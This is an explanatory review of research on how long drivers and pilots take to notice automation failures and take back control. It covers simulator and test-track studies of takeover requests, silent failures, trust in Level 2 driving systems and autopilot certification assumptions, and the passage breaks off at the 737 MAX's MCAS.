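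For about 10 seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. The number then rose sharply and levelled off only after 35 to 40 seconds. When the automation had switched off because drivers were looking away, their gaze was also unsettled for up to 40 seconds. When it had switched off on schedule, they watched the road more steadily from the start, so an expected takeover is evidently easier to recover from.

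Merat and colleagues suggest that 40 seconds might count as a comfortable transition time. This is not an estimate of how long drivers need to avoid a crash, because the minute they analysed included no emergency that would have forced drivers to recover faster. Steady steering is also not a reliable measure of understanding, since a driver can hold the lane while unaware of a motorcycle alongside, or wobble while knowing where it is.

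### Fast reactions and considered ones

If acting and understanding are separate processes, different factors should predict the speed of each. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tested this with 466 takeovers in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, using a set-up that matches their group's work on adaptive time budgets.

The researchers timed three responses: pressing a button to enable manual control, looking back at the road, and making the first deliberate input. They trained a machine-learning model to predict each time from the driver's age, experience and driving style. Then they added measures of situation awareness or of spare capacity, meaning how far a driver's ability to handle the takeover exceeded its demands. Both sets of measures combined drivers' own ratings with eye movements. The table shows how much adding each set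 reduced the model's prediction error.

| Response | After adding situation awareness | After adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the button | 9.2% | 2.8% (not significant) |
| Looking back at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (not significant) |
| First deliberate input | 5.6% | 11.8% |

Drivers who were alert and had been glancing at the road before the request were quicker to press the button and look up. The timing of the deliberate input depended more on whether drivers felt able to cope. Adding situation awareness to a model that already included spare capacity did not significantly change its predictions for that input. Drivers who took longer to act also checked their side mirrors more, which suggests that some were using the time to find out whether the next lane was free. But they also spent longer looking at the car's display, so others may have been confused.

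This supports only a rough distinction between reflexive and considered responses. Drivers rated themselves after each takeover, so someone who had just struggled may have given a low rating for that reason. Even the best model typically mispredicted the time of the first deliberate input by about 1.1 seconds. But the result does show why a quick button press is poor evidence of understanding, because the press reflects the driver's alertness before the request more than any decision about what to do next.

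The kind of hazard also affects how drivers take over. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, compared takeovers for a pedestrian with takeovers for a crash scene, while drivers did nothing else, held a conversation or did a memory task. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, and the type of hazard had a larger effect than the secondary task. One likely reason is that drivers have to predict where a pedestrian will go, while a wreck stays still.

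### Two time scales

Together, the experiments suggest that people take longer to know why they are acting than to act. The table compares the times, which run from the start of viewing in the video experiment and from the takeover request or the return to manual control in the others.

| What the driver has done or knows | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *Acting* | | |
| Eyes have left the other task | 0.5 s on average | Gold |
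| Hands are on the wheel | 1.5 s on average | Gold |
| First deliberate input | 2.7 s on average | Zhang and colleagues |
| Automation is off, after Tetris | 7–8 s for 90% of drivers | Kuehn and colleagues |
| *Knowing* | | |
| Which lanes the other cars are in | about 3 s | Lu and colleagues |
| How many cars there are | about 7 s | Lu and colleagues |
| Where a hidden hazard might be | at least 8 s for younger drivers | Samuel and colleagues |
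| How far away the cars are | about 12 s | Lu and colleagues |
| What the mirrors and speedometer show, after Tetris | 12–15 s for 90% of drivers | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Which cars are slightly faster or slower | 20 s or more | Lu and colleagues |

The times for acting have much stronger support, since more than a hundred experiments have measured them.

There is firm evidence that awareness is still growing after most drivers have acted, because map reconstruction, hazard detection and eye movements all show it, and these are very different methods with different weaknesses. The evidence for how long awareness takes is much less firm. Each time in the lower half of the table rests on one or two experiments, none of them on a real road. A fair summary is that drivers need 7 to 12 seconds to form a reasonable picture of motorway traffic, but this range should not be treated as a threshold,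 because awareness grows gradually.

There is also no clear point at which more time stops helping. In a web-based experiment, Tan and Zhang gave 31 people between 6 and 60 seconds' notice of a motorway exit, and found that 16 to 60 seconds' notice benefited situation awareness. This is useful for planning exits, which a car can announce well in advance, but has little bearing on an obstacle that comes into view 5 seconds ahead.

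### Is partial awareness enough?

Drivers rarely need to know everything about the traffic around them to avoid a crash. Someone about to hit a stopped lorry has to see that it is blocking the lane and that the car is approaching it fast, but doesn't need to know the speed of a van two lanes over. In such cases, the long time it takes to regain full awareness has little to do with whether the driver could have prevented the crash, and the 20 seconds it takes to judge relative speeds does not excuse a failure to brake.

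There is good evidence for this objection. In the study by Kuehn and colleagues, distracted drivers braked no later than manual drivers when something critical happened immediately after the takeover request. They also followed other vehicles no more closely and drove somewhat more slowly, which suggests caution. Lu and colleagues concede that drivers can often ignore the cars behind them, although their own test counted those cars like any others. Manual drivers don't have perfect awareness either, and nobody thinks this excuses them from braking.

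But even partial awareness takes time. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment by Mok (2015) in which few drivers safely handled a hazard 2 seconds after taking over, while drivers with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better. Two seconds may be enough to grab the wheel and press a pedal, but drivers also have to see the hazard and leave the car enough distance to slow down.

The objection is also strongest where braking in a straight line is the right response, and weaker where the driver needs the missing knowledge to respond safely. To swerve safely, a driver must check a mirror and judge how fast anything in the next lane is approaching. Hard braking can be dangerous with a lorry close behind. With a latent hazard, there may be nothing visible to brake for until a pedestrian steps out, so a driver who does not understand the wider situation will not know there is any reason to slow down.

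The time needed therefore depends on which response would have prevented the harm. Suppose two drivers look up from their phones after a takeover request, and each has 6 seconds before reaching a stopped car in plain view. If one watches the car get closer and never brakes, the time it takes to rebuild full awareness is no defence, since seeing the car was enough to know to brake. If the other swerves after 3 seconds and hits a motorcyclist coming up from behind, the slow return of awareness matters a great deal, because swerving safely required knowing about the traffic behind.

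## What happens when the automation fails without a warning?

When the automation fails silently, the driver has to notice the failure before responding to it. The only cues are the car's movement and the view ahead. The car may drift towards the edge of its lane, or the car in front may look bigger when it should not. In one experiment, drivers who were watching the road took about 1 second to act on an obvious steering failure and nearly 6 seconds to act on a subtle one. In another, some drivers looked straight at an obstacle and never acted.

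Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, uses "silent failure" only for breakdowns and treats design limits separately. The driver has the same job in both cases. The distinction can still matter for blame, because a manufacturer can describe a design limit in the owner's manual but cannot tell the driver when the system will break down.

### Noticing that the car is drifting

The most systematic evidence on detection comes from *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020). Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds sat in a simulator while the automation steered round a bend at 29 km/h. A few seconds into each trial, the automation developed a constant steering error and the car began to drift. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. The researchers graded each failure by how long the car would take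 to leave its lane if the driver did nothing, which ranged from 2.2 to 19.5 seconds. In half the trials, drivers also had to count certain letters in a stream of speech, which occupied their minds but not their eyes.

If *F* is the time the car would take to leave the lane and *L* is the time still left when the driver takes over, the average result without the letter task was:

*L* = 0.33 + 0.36 *F*

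The takeover time is *F* − *L*, or 0.64 *F* − 0.33 seconds. The table applies the fitted model to the four failures the drivers met most often.

| Time until the car would leave the lane | Takeover time | Takeover time with the letter task | Time left at takeover, without the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.2 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.8 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 4.4 s | 2.9 s |
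| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 6.0 s | 3.8 s |

Drivers took longer to respond when they had more time, as they do after a takeover request, but probably for different reasons. A driver who hears a request and sees an empty road may choose to take a few more seconds. In a silent failure, some of the delay is unavoidable, because a slow drift is hard to tell from normal driving at first. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers add up small errors over time and act when the total is large enough, so a small error has to last longer before they respond.

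The letter task had a small effect. It delayed takeovers by 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and drivers then turned the wheel about 12 per cent less than drivers who were equally close to the edge without the task. Differences between the same person's responses mattered more, making up about 61 per cent of the variation that the model predicts. Differences between people made up about 35 per cent. A single late response is therefore poor evidence that someone is a slow or careless driver, since the same person might have been in time on another occasion.

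In the simulator, drivers left the road in only 0.25 per cent of trials. To see what might happen on real roads, Mole and colleagues considered a car that stops turning in a bend and goes straight on. At speed *v* in a bend of radius *R*, the car moves sideways by about *v*²*t*²/2*R* in *t* seconds. If its centre starts a distance *d* from the edge of the lane, it reaches the edge after √(2*Rd*)/*v* seconds. For a car that starts in the middle of a lane 3.65 metres wide, that is 1.6 seconds on a rural bend with a radius of 500 metres at 60 mph (97 km/h), and 2.7 seconds on a motorway bend with a radius of 2,000 metres at 70 mph (113 km/h).

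For a failure that leaves 2 seconds, the model predicts that the car will leave the lane 1.3 per cent of the time, or 4.4 per cent with the letter task. These predictions are for people who know that a failure is coming, since each participant sat through 192 trials and every trial contained one, although some were too slight to need a response. When Mole and colleagues added one second to the response time, the predicted share of lane departures rose above 75 per cent on both the rural and the motorway bend. One second is about the difference that Zhang and colleagues found between first and second takeovers.

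That jump is the most useful result for judging blame. On a tight bend, a driver who is attentive but not expecting the failure may well miss it, even though a driver waiting for it will usually catch it. The 75 per cent is only a rough guide, because the added second is an assumption borrowed from requested takeovers. The simulator may also have made detection harder than in a real car, because it had no engine noise and did not move.

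### When the car runs wide

Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, tested drivers who had no such preparation. They designed their study for the experts who advise courts on whether a driver could have avoided a crash. These experts still use reaction times from manual driving.

The failure in the simulator copied one that the team had recorded in real cars with Volkswagen's and Tesla's Level 2 systems. International rules limit the sideways acceleration that such a system may produce to 3 metres per second squared. A car that stays within this limit can follow a bend of radius *R* only up to √(3*R*) metres per second. The bend in the simulator had a radius of 190 metres, so a car going faster than 86 km/h would run wide. The drivers had travelled almost 9 kilometres without trouble before they reached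 it.

One of the 32 participants distrusted the system and steered through the bend by hand. The other 31 participants' cars all crossed into the oncoming lane, where another car was 2.75 seconds away. They stayed there for 1.9 seconds on average and covered 40 metres. A message telling the driver to take over appeared about a third of a second after the car crossed the line, too late to help. The drivers said they had noticed the problem from the car's position.

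Paula and colleagues split the response into stages, starting when the front wheel touched the centre line. Drivers took an average of 0.37 seconds to begin moving a hand and another 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and start steering, so their first deliberate input came after about 0.8 seconds. They took another 0.65 seconds to turn the wheel as far as they needed. Adding the likely range for each stage gives a total of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for an urgent, surprising event in manual driving. Much of the difference comes from the time drivers took to return their hands to the wheel. Twenty-nine of the 31 drivers had their hands on or between their knees, which the system allowed for up to 15 seconds at a time.

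Paula and colleagues' experiment shows that ordinary people who have come to trust a system can respond quickly and still be too late. Their conclusion that drivers could not have avoided leaving the lane is true of drivers who wait for the car to reach the line before they react, but the experiment does not establish it for everyone. The measurement leaves out the time when the car was drifting towards the line, and no comparison group drove the same bend manually. The drivers in Leeds, who expected trouble, nearly always took over before the car reached the edge.

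Knowing about the system did not help. Half the participants had experience with driver assistance and had read a sheet about the system's limits, based on the carmakers' manuals, but they spent as long in the oncoming lane as the others.

The same people also faced phantom braking, in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there. A collision warning sounded, but it was false. A lorry was following close behind, and the only way to cancel the braking was to press the accelerator. Of the 32 people, seven did so, seven pressed the brake, nine did nothing, and nine put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it. The information sheet gave the correct response, but those who had read it did no better than the rest. So a driver who has read the manual may know the right response but be unable to produce it in a second or two.

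### Looming and the build-up of evidence

A driver can at least see a drifting car move relative to the lane markings. When the car fails to brake, the main cue is looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer. If *θ* is the angle the object takes up in the driver's view, dividing *θ* by its growth rate gives *τ*, an estimate of the time to collision. The inverse, 1/*τ*, measures how strong the looming is. Five seconds from impact, it is 0.2 per second, meaning the image is growing by 20 per cent a second.

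Looming is faint at first, so most of the evidence that a car ahead is standing still comes late. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, a stationary car 1.8 metres wide takes up about a quarter of a degree of the driver's view when it is 12 seconds away, and its image widens by only 0.02 degrees a second. At 3 seconds away, the image widens 16 times as fast.

Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, in *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?*, built this idea into a model of braking. It treats the driver's readiness to brake as a quantity *A* that builds up over time, and the driver brakes when *A* reaches 1:

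d*A*/d*t* = *k* (1/*τ*<sub>actual</sub> − 1/*τ*<sub>expected</sub>) − *m* + noise

The term in brackets is the looming that the driver did not expect. The gain *k* sets how strongly the driver responds to it, *m* stands for all the other evidence for and against braking, and the noise makes responses vary. A manual driver expects no looming, so all of it counts. Adaptive cruise control normally brakes for the car ahead, so a driver using it expects the gap to shrink a little before the car slows, and the looming this produces does not count.

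To test the model, 49 drivers followed a van at 100 km/h in a moving simulator. In the first drive they had ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed, so they had to brake whenever the van did. In the second they had adaptive cruise control, which silently failed to react in two of six braking events. Drivers braked later when the adaptive system failed than with ordinary cruise control. They braked sooner when the van slowed more sharply, and sooner in the second failure than in the first.

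Two explanations fitted the delay about equally well. Drivers may have been waiting for the system to brake, or monitoring it may have made them less alert, which the model represents by reducing *k* from 4.8 to 1.6. A statistical comparison slightly favoured lower alertness. But the explanation based on expectation predicted the average delay with the settings from the first drive unchanged. The drivers' accounts also support it. Asked what had first alarmed them, 27 of the 49 said the car had not braked as they expected, and 12 said they had come too close to the van. Nine had not noticed any failure.

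A rough calculation shows how much either explanation could matter. Suppose a stopped lorry comes into view 5 seconds ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h, and a firm stop has to begin at least 2.3 seconds before impact. If we leave out *m* and the noise, a driver with a gain of 4.8 who expects no looming brakes after 0.9 seconds. With a gain of 1.6, the driver brakes after 2.3 seconds, only 0.4 seconds before it is too late. If the driver instead expects the car to start braking when the lorry is 3 seconds away, no evidence of a failure builds up until then, which leaves the driver 0.7 seconds to start braking. These figures are illustrative, because the researchers fitted the model to a braking van, not a stationary lorry.

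The delay could be longer on real roads than in the simulator, because the drivers had already braked for the van six times in the first drive and had little time to get used to the adaptive system before it failed.

### Watching the hazard and not acting

If drivers respond to what they did not expect, a driver who fully expects the car to handle an obstacle might watch the obstacle approach and do nothing. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), which reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, found that some did. In the two experiments that produced its best-known result, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit an obstacle while looking at it.

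*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes these two experiments in detail. The drivers supervised a Volvo that appeared to drive itself at up to 70 km/h, although a person in the back seat controlled it. For 30 minutes they followed another car without incident. Then they approached either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag in their lane. They could first see the object over a crest, when it was about 11 seconds away. The car in front hid it again about 3 seconds later, then suddenly changed lanes and fully revealed the object when it was about 3 seconds (60 metres) away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

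The experimenters had told the drivers to supervise the car at all times and step in when necessary. Sixty of the 76 had received classroom training, and the instructions gave objects in the lane as an example of something the car could not handle. Drivers who looked away too often or for too long received reminders.

Lack of time does not explain the crashes. A firm stop from 70 km/h takes 32 metres, so a driver who first understood the danger at 60 metres still had about 1.5 seconds to start braking, and longer to start steering around the object. Fifty-five drivers avoided it. Most had also shown surprise, such as a change of expression or posture, about 7.5 seconds before reaching it.

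Inattention in the final seconds does not explain the crashes either. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last 2 seconds. Yet about half of those who crashed never began to steer, a third never put a hand on the wheel, and none braked.

Already having their hands on the wheel didn't help drivers either. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to, and the two groups started to steer at about the same time. Paula's drivers did lose 0.44 seconds reaching for the wheel, but they faced a different kind of failure. When the car runs wide, drivers know at once what to do, and how soon they do it depends on where their hands are. When there is an obstacle ahead, drivers who think the car will steer around it have no reason to move the wheel.

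Trust did separate the drivers. After the test, 46 reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation and 26 reported low trust. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group. The low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the object and the high-trust drivers 1.1 seconds before, although both groups had shown surprise at about the same time. In interviews, 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

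The drivers gave these answers after the event, and someone who has just hit an inflatable car has a motive to say they were relying on the automation. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that the outcome may have influenced the ratings, and they treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. High trust was also not enough to cause a crash, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided one. Earlier inattention may also have contributed, as about 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. They may have been looking at the object without being ready to judge what it meant.

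The result gives reasons both for and against blaming the drivers who failed to act. They had enough time, a clear view and explicit instructions, and most drivers in the same situation did act. But all the drivers had agreed to supervise the car, and more than a quarter of them made the same mistake after it had driven faultlessly for half an hour. It is hard to attribute such a common mistake to individual carelessness alone.

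### The same hazard without automation

The Swedish tests had no group of manual drivers, so they could not show whether automation was responsible for the crashes. A similar test in Germany included such a group. Wiggerich, in *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, put 39 people who had never used such systems in a Tesla Model 3. Twenty used its Level 2 system, Autopilot, and 19 drove manually. Participants followed another car at up to 60 km/h for about 30 minutes, until it swerved at the last moment to avoid a stationary target. Because of a bend in the track, the target was visible for at least 10 seconds before the participant would reach it.

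Three of the 20 Autopilot drivers hit the target, and none of the manual drivers did. With groups this small, that difference could be due to chance, but the difference in safety margins is much clearer. At their closest, manual drivers were on average 3.8 seconds from a collision and Autopilot drivers 1.3 seconds. Half of the Autopilot drivers came within 1 second, but no manual driver did. All drivers in both groups had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

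When the target first came into view, many of the manual drivers slowed down and dropped back to see what would happen, and some changed lanes before the car in front did, so they were not simply quicker to react. Most of the Autopilot drivers waited for the system to deal with the target or warn them. Wiggerich suggests that the controls may have discouraged them from acting early, because braking would have switched the system off and increasing the gap took several presses of a button.

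*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, also found that drivers using Level 2 automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers acted before they had to. Paula and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen in which a sudden crosswind pushed the car towards the oncoming lane. Drivers using Level 2 automation took 1.27 seconds to steer, compared with 0.69 seconds for manual drivers. Paula and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers who knew the system and its limits braked as quickly as in manual driving, so the delay is not inevitable.

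Wiggerich wanted to develop a test for consumer ratings. Under the code of practice he used, a situation counts as controllable by 85 per cent of drivers if all 20 people in a sample manage it. If 15 per cent of all drivers would fail, a sample of 20 would contain no failures only about 4 per cent of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the true share is lower. Autopilot did not pass, but a system could pass even if one driver in ten would hit the target.

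### What a warning changes

None of the 17 Volvo employees in the roadworks test crashed, even though they were playing a game when the takeover request came and so were far less attentive than the people who hit the inflatable car or the bag. Pipkorn, whose thesis covers both experiments, emphasises that the employees could resume control before the roadworks came into view.

In many simulator experiments, by contrast, the takeover request comes when the obstacle appears. The driver has to spend part of the available time getting ready, and so starts steering later than a manual driver would, when the car is closer to the obstacle. Pipkorn argues that this late start may cause some of the poor steering that researchers attribute to a loss of awareness.

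A request also removes the mistaken expectation that the car will act, so it is no longer reasonable for the driver to wait. But the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the request, because the roadworks were less of an emergency and the drivers met them three times during the experiment. By the later runs, they had a good idea of what was coming.

### Time and attention in real crashes

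The two collisions the NTSB investigated look more like the test-track crashes than like failures that left no time to act. The hazards were in the line of sight for about 12 and 5 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for the fully revealed object on the Swedish track, and neither driver braked. Inattention largely explains why the San Antonio driver didn't brake. Because alcohol and a phone were involved in the Philadelphia crash, it is impossible to say whether that driver also expected the car to stop.

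Crashes like these cannot show how often drivers have enough time, because investigators see only the cases that ended badly. The driver who swerved around the Honda in San Antonio appears in the record only because someone else hit it. Pipkorn notes that earlier NTSB investigations of crashes with automation also found disengaged drivers who had their hands off the wheel for long periods. Holding the wheel made no difference on the test track, so having their hands off it may have been more a sign that these drivers trusted the car than a cause of the crashes.

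Data recorders will settle some of these questions. Paula and colleagues expect new cars under a revised United Nations regulation to store what the assistance systems did in the last 5 seconds before a collision. Such a record could show that the automation was on and that nobody braked, but not what the driver expected the car to do. In the San Antonio crash, the record would have started 7 seconds after the Honda came into view.

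## How long do pilots take when an autopilot fails or surprises them?

Pilots take from about 1 second to more than 4 minutes to deal with an automation failure, depending mostly on how obvious the failure is and whether they expected it. In one simulator study, half the pilots responded to a violent roll within 3.1 seconds, but half needed more than 34 seconds to realise that a faulty instrument was misleading the autopilot. Aircraft manufacturers have long relied on a single figure of about 4 seconds, with 1 second to recognise a malfunction and 3 to react. There is little evidence for that figure, but Boeing used it in designing the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

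### Where the 4 seconds come from

Before an autopilot goes into service, test pilots make it fail on purpose and wait before recovering, because other pilots will not react at once. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells them to wait until 3 seconds after a pilot would recognise the malfunction, and manufacturers often allow 1 second for recognition. In a small aircraft, the failure must not cause a bank of more than 60 degrees in that time. During a landing approach, the wait after recognition is only 1 second, on the theory that pilots then watch their instruments more closely.

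In their FAA report *Automation in General Aviation*, Beringer and Harris (1997) found only hints of where these figures came from. Cooling and Herbers wrote in a 1983 article on autopilot lawsuits that no studies supported either the 3-second or the 1-second figure. An FAA office later suggested that the figures came from a 1960s study of airline pilots at an air force base, but Beringer and Harris cite only a personal communication for this.

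In 2019 an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), also looked for supporting studies and found none. JATR brought together experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how the FAA had certified the 737 MAX. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), traces the 3 seconds to a time when crews constantly monitored the autopilot, and cites FAA guidance from 1968. Autopilots have since become much more reliable, and JATR doubts that pilots still watch them as closely.

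JATR also found that manufacturers seemed to be treating the figure as a prediction that an airline pilot would respond correctly within 4 seconds. The waiting time in a flight test is meant only as the minimum delay that the aircraft must tolerate. Manufacturers had to justify their recognition time only if it was shorter than 1 second, so they could assume exactly 1 second without evidence. Test pilots also know which failure is coming and how to respond, while a pilot on an ordinary flight expects no failure.

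### Obvious failures and subtle ones

Beringer and Harris tested how average pilots in general aviation, meaning civilian flying outside the airlines, compare with the official times. They put 29 pilots in a simulator of a Piper Malibu, a small propeller aircraft. All were qualified to fly on instruments and had at least 300 hours of experience. The pilots believed the study was about routine use of autopilots. The automation failed four times during a flight of just over an hour, with 13 to 15 minutes between failures.

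In the most obvious failure, the autopilot rolled the aircraft at 6 degrees a second. The pilots took a median of 8.5 seconds to disconnect it, with times ranging from 1.8 to 107.1 seconds. Eighteen pilots disconnected it before doing anything else, taking 5.9 seconds on average. Ten others first flew against the autopilot, either overpowering it or using a mode that let them steer while it stayed on. The table gives each group's average time to disconnect in this failure and in two subtler ones.

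| Failure | Pilots who disconnected first | Pilots who first flew against the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Roll at 6° a second | 5.9 s | 26.3 s |
| Roll at 1° a second | 11.7 s | 37.5 s |
| Pitch drift at 0.2° a second | 17.7 s | 46.2 s |

The averages for the pitch drift leave out three pilots who never diagnosed it and flew on by hand with the autopilot still connected.

The longer times overstate how slowly those pilots acted. Takeover time ends at the first deliberate control input, such as holding the wings level against the autopilot, even if the autopilot stays on for another 20 seconds. If unopposed, a roll of 6 degrees a second would take a level aircraft past 60 degrees of bank after 10 seconds. Yet only one pilot exceeded 60 degrees in any of the recoveries, and otherwise the aircraft stayed within its limits of attitude and speed. The 5.9-second average is a better guide to takeover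 time, because disconnecting the autopilot was the first significant action those 18 pilots took. That average is still almost 2 seconds longer than the official 4 seconds.

Some pilots chose to delay disconnecting the autopilot. Several said they would fly through a mild failure while trying to diagnose it, and Beringer and Harris note that some organisations prefer this to disconnecting at once. A pilot who owns the aircraft also has a financial reason to watch the fault longer, because a good description saves the repair technician time. In the slow roll failure, the pilots who flew against the autopilot had spent nearly twice as many recent hours in training as those who disconnected first. A late disconnection can therefore be a considered policy, though a risky one if the failure is serious.

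Pilots who had experienced an autopilot failure more recently tended to respond faster in three of the four failures. The correlations were moderate (0.38 to 0.54) and cannot show that recent experience caused the faster responses. Beringer and Harris found no support for the shorter wait during an approach. Pilots who had the fourth failure on approach responded no faster on average than those who had it in a climb, although with only 25 usable results the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

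Beringer and Harris chose more dangerous failures for their second study. Some of the 24 pilots had taken part in the first study nine months earlier, but they did no better than the newcomers. The table gives median times.

| Failure | First step | Later step | Pilots who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent roll at 12–15° a second | 3.1 s to first response | 3.1 s to disconnect | 24 of 24 |
| Slow pitch drift downwards | 12.5 s to first response | 15.4 s to disconnect | 24 of 24 |
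| Faulty attitude indicator | 21.7 s to level the wings | 34.8 s to recognise the problem | 24 of 24 |
| Runaway trim, nose down | 6.1 s to first action | 16.1 s to pull the circuit breaker | 11 of 24 |

The official figure fits the results for the violent roll fairly well. The slowest pilot responded after 4.9 seconds, and about 90 per cent had responded within 4.5. Beringer and Harris conclude that the guidelines seem adequate for failures that develop fast and need only a simple response. Pilots had little time to spare, though, because at 15 degrees a second a level aircraft reaches 60 degrees of bank in 4 seconds. Most stayed well below that angle because they steered against the roll before or while disconnecting the autopilot. The simulator did not move, so in a real aircraft the pilots might have felt the roll and reacted sooner.

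The faulty attitude indicator, which displays the aircraft's pitch and bank, drifted slowly to one side, and the autopilot followed it, banking the aircraft the other way. Helped by a faint horizon between the cloud layers, pilots typically had the wings level about 13 seconds before they recognised the general problem. One pilot took more than 4 minutes to identify the instrument as the cause. The aircraft banked to an average of 48 degrees in this slow failure, compared with 38 in the violent one. A slow failure gives the pilot more time, but much of that time may pass before the pilot notices anything.

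### When a quick response is not enough

More than half the pilots in the second study failed to recover from a runaway trim. Trim holds an aircraft's nose at a chosen angle so the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. In this failure, an electric motor kept driving the trim towards nose down. The autopilot hid the failure at first by counteracting the trim, but it could not do so for long. Pilots could interrupt the motor by holding down the disconnect switch, but they had to pull a circuit breaker to stop it permanently.

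Most pilots did something within a few seconds, and 75 per cent acted within 10. But the experimenters had to freeze the simulator for 13 of the 24 because the aircraft was about to hit the ground or was flying too fast. In one typical case, the nose was 18 degrees below the horizon after less than 7 seconds. An alarm sounded for half the pilots but made no apparent difference, since seven of the 13 who failed had it and six did not. Two pilots in the first study never heard this alarm, possibly because of high-frequency hearing loss.

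A real Malibu's autopilot disconnects itself when the trim runs away, so the 13 failures do not represent the risk in that aircraft. Beringer and Harris left that protection out because some other autopilots lack it. But their result shows that a short takeover time can be misleading. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot after 6 seconds and then pulls on the controls has acted promptly, but the trim motor may still be running.

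Airline pilots also take a long time over failures they have to diagnose. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Test pilot and airline pilot differences in facing unexpected events*, put 16 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. When the airspeed readings became unreliable, test pilots reacted after 23.4 seconds on average and airline pilots after 42.6. With so few pilots, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the test pilots were faster even without advance warning of the fault. A certification test that uses test pilots and tells them about the failure in advance is therefore likely to underestimate an airline pilot's response time, both because test pilots react faster and because they are expecting the failure.

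### Startle and surprise

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues distinguish surprise from startle, which people often confuse. Surprise is a mismatch between new information and what a person expected. Startle is a more physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A pilot can have either reaction without the other, such as surprise at a slow, harmless failure or startle at a loud bang they knew was coming.

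Startle causes acute stress, which can disrupt both the pilot's thinking and handling of the controls. A surprised pilot has misunderstood the situation and must work out what is happening before choosing what to do. Stress can make this harder, so a pilot who is both startled and surprised may do worst.

When airline pilots rehearse emergencies, they usually know the emergency is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested whether this training works when an emergency is unexpected. According to Landman and colleagues' summary, pilots took longer to respond to unexpected events and had substantial difficulty applying procedures they had learned. JATR adds that even for expected events, these pilots took substantially longer to respond than the FAA's guidance allows.

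Casner and colleagues did not report checking how surprised their pilots were, so Landman and colleagues designed an experiment to check this. They gave 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, a briefing and eight practice recoveries in a moving simulator. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to lower the nose. The experimenters caused the stall with a sudden tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in 5 seconds.

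The pilots knew that one of the two stalls would come as they crossed a landmark. Before the other, the experimenters told them that a new part of the session, about illusions of movement, was beginning. Just before that stall, they asked the pilot to look down at a chart and rate any motion sickness. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first and half had it second.

Pilots made their first response after 2.0 seconds when they expected the stall and after 4.1 seconds when they did not. Part of this difference comes from looking down at the chart, as Landman and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't measure surprise alone. Pilots also recovered less well when they did not expect the stall. The table shows how many pilots met each of four criteria that the researchers derived from the FAA's recovery procedure.

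| Step | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disengage the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before making other large inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Keep the nose down for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot met more of the criteria when surprised than when prepared. In the unexpected stall, the pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 and their startle at 4.3, and they were not significantly more anxious than in the expected stall. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from misunderstanding the situation rather than from fright. One pilot described having to switch from one mental image to another.

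Surprise made the pilots slower and less orderly, but all 20 still recovered safely, losing about 1,700 feet (520 metres) when surprised, compared with 1,500 feet when prepared. However, they had practised stall recoveries shortly before, and nobody's life was at risk. A pilot who last practised months ago may do worse, which weakens the argument that it is fair to expect someone who has learned a procedure to carry it out under any conditions.

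### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off, so the pilots in both crashes were already flying by hand when it began to move the stabiliser against their wishes.

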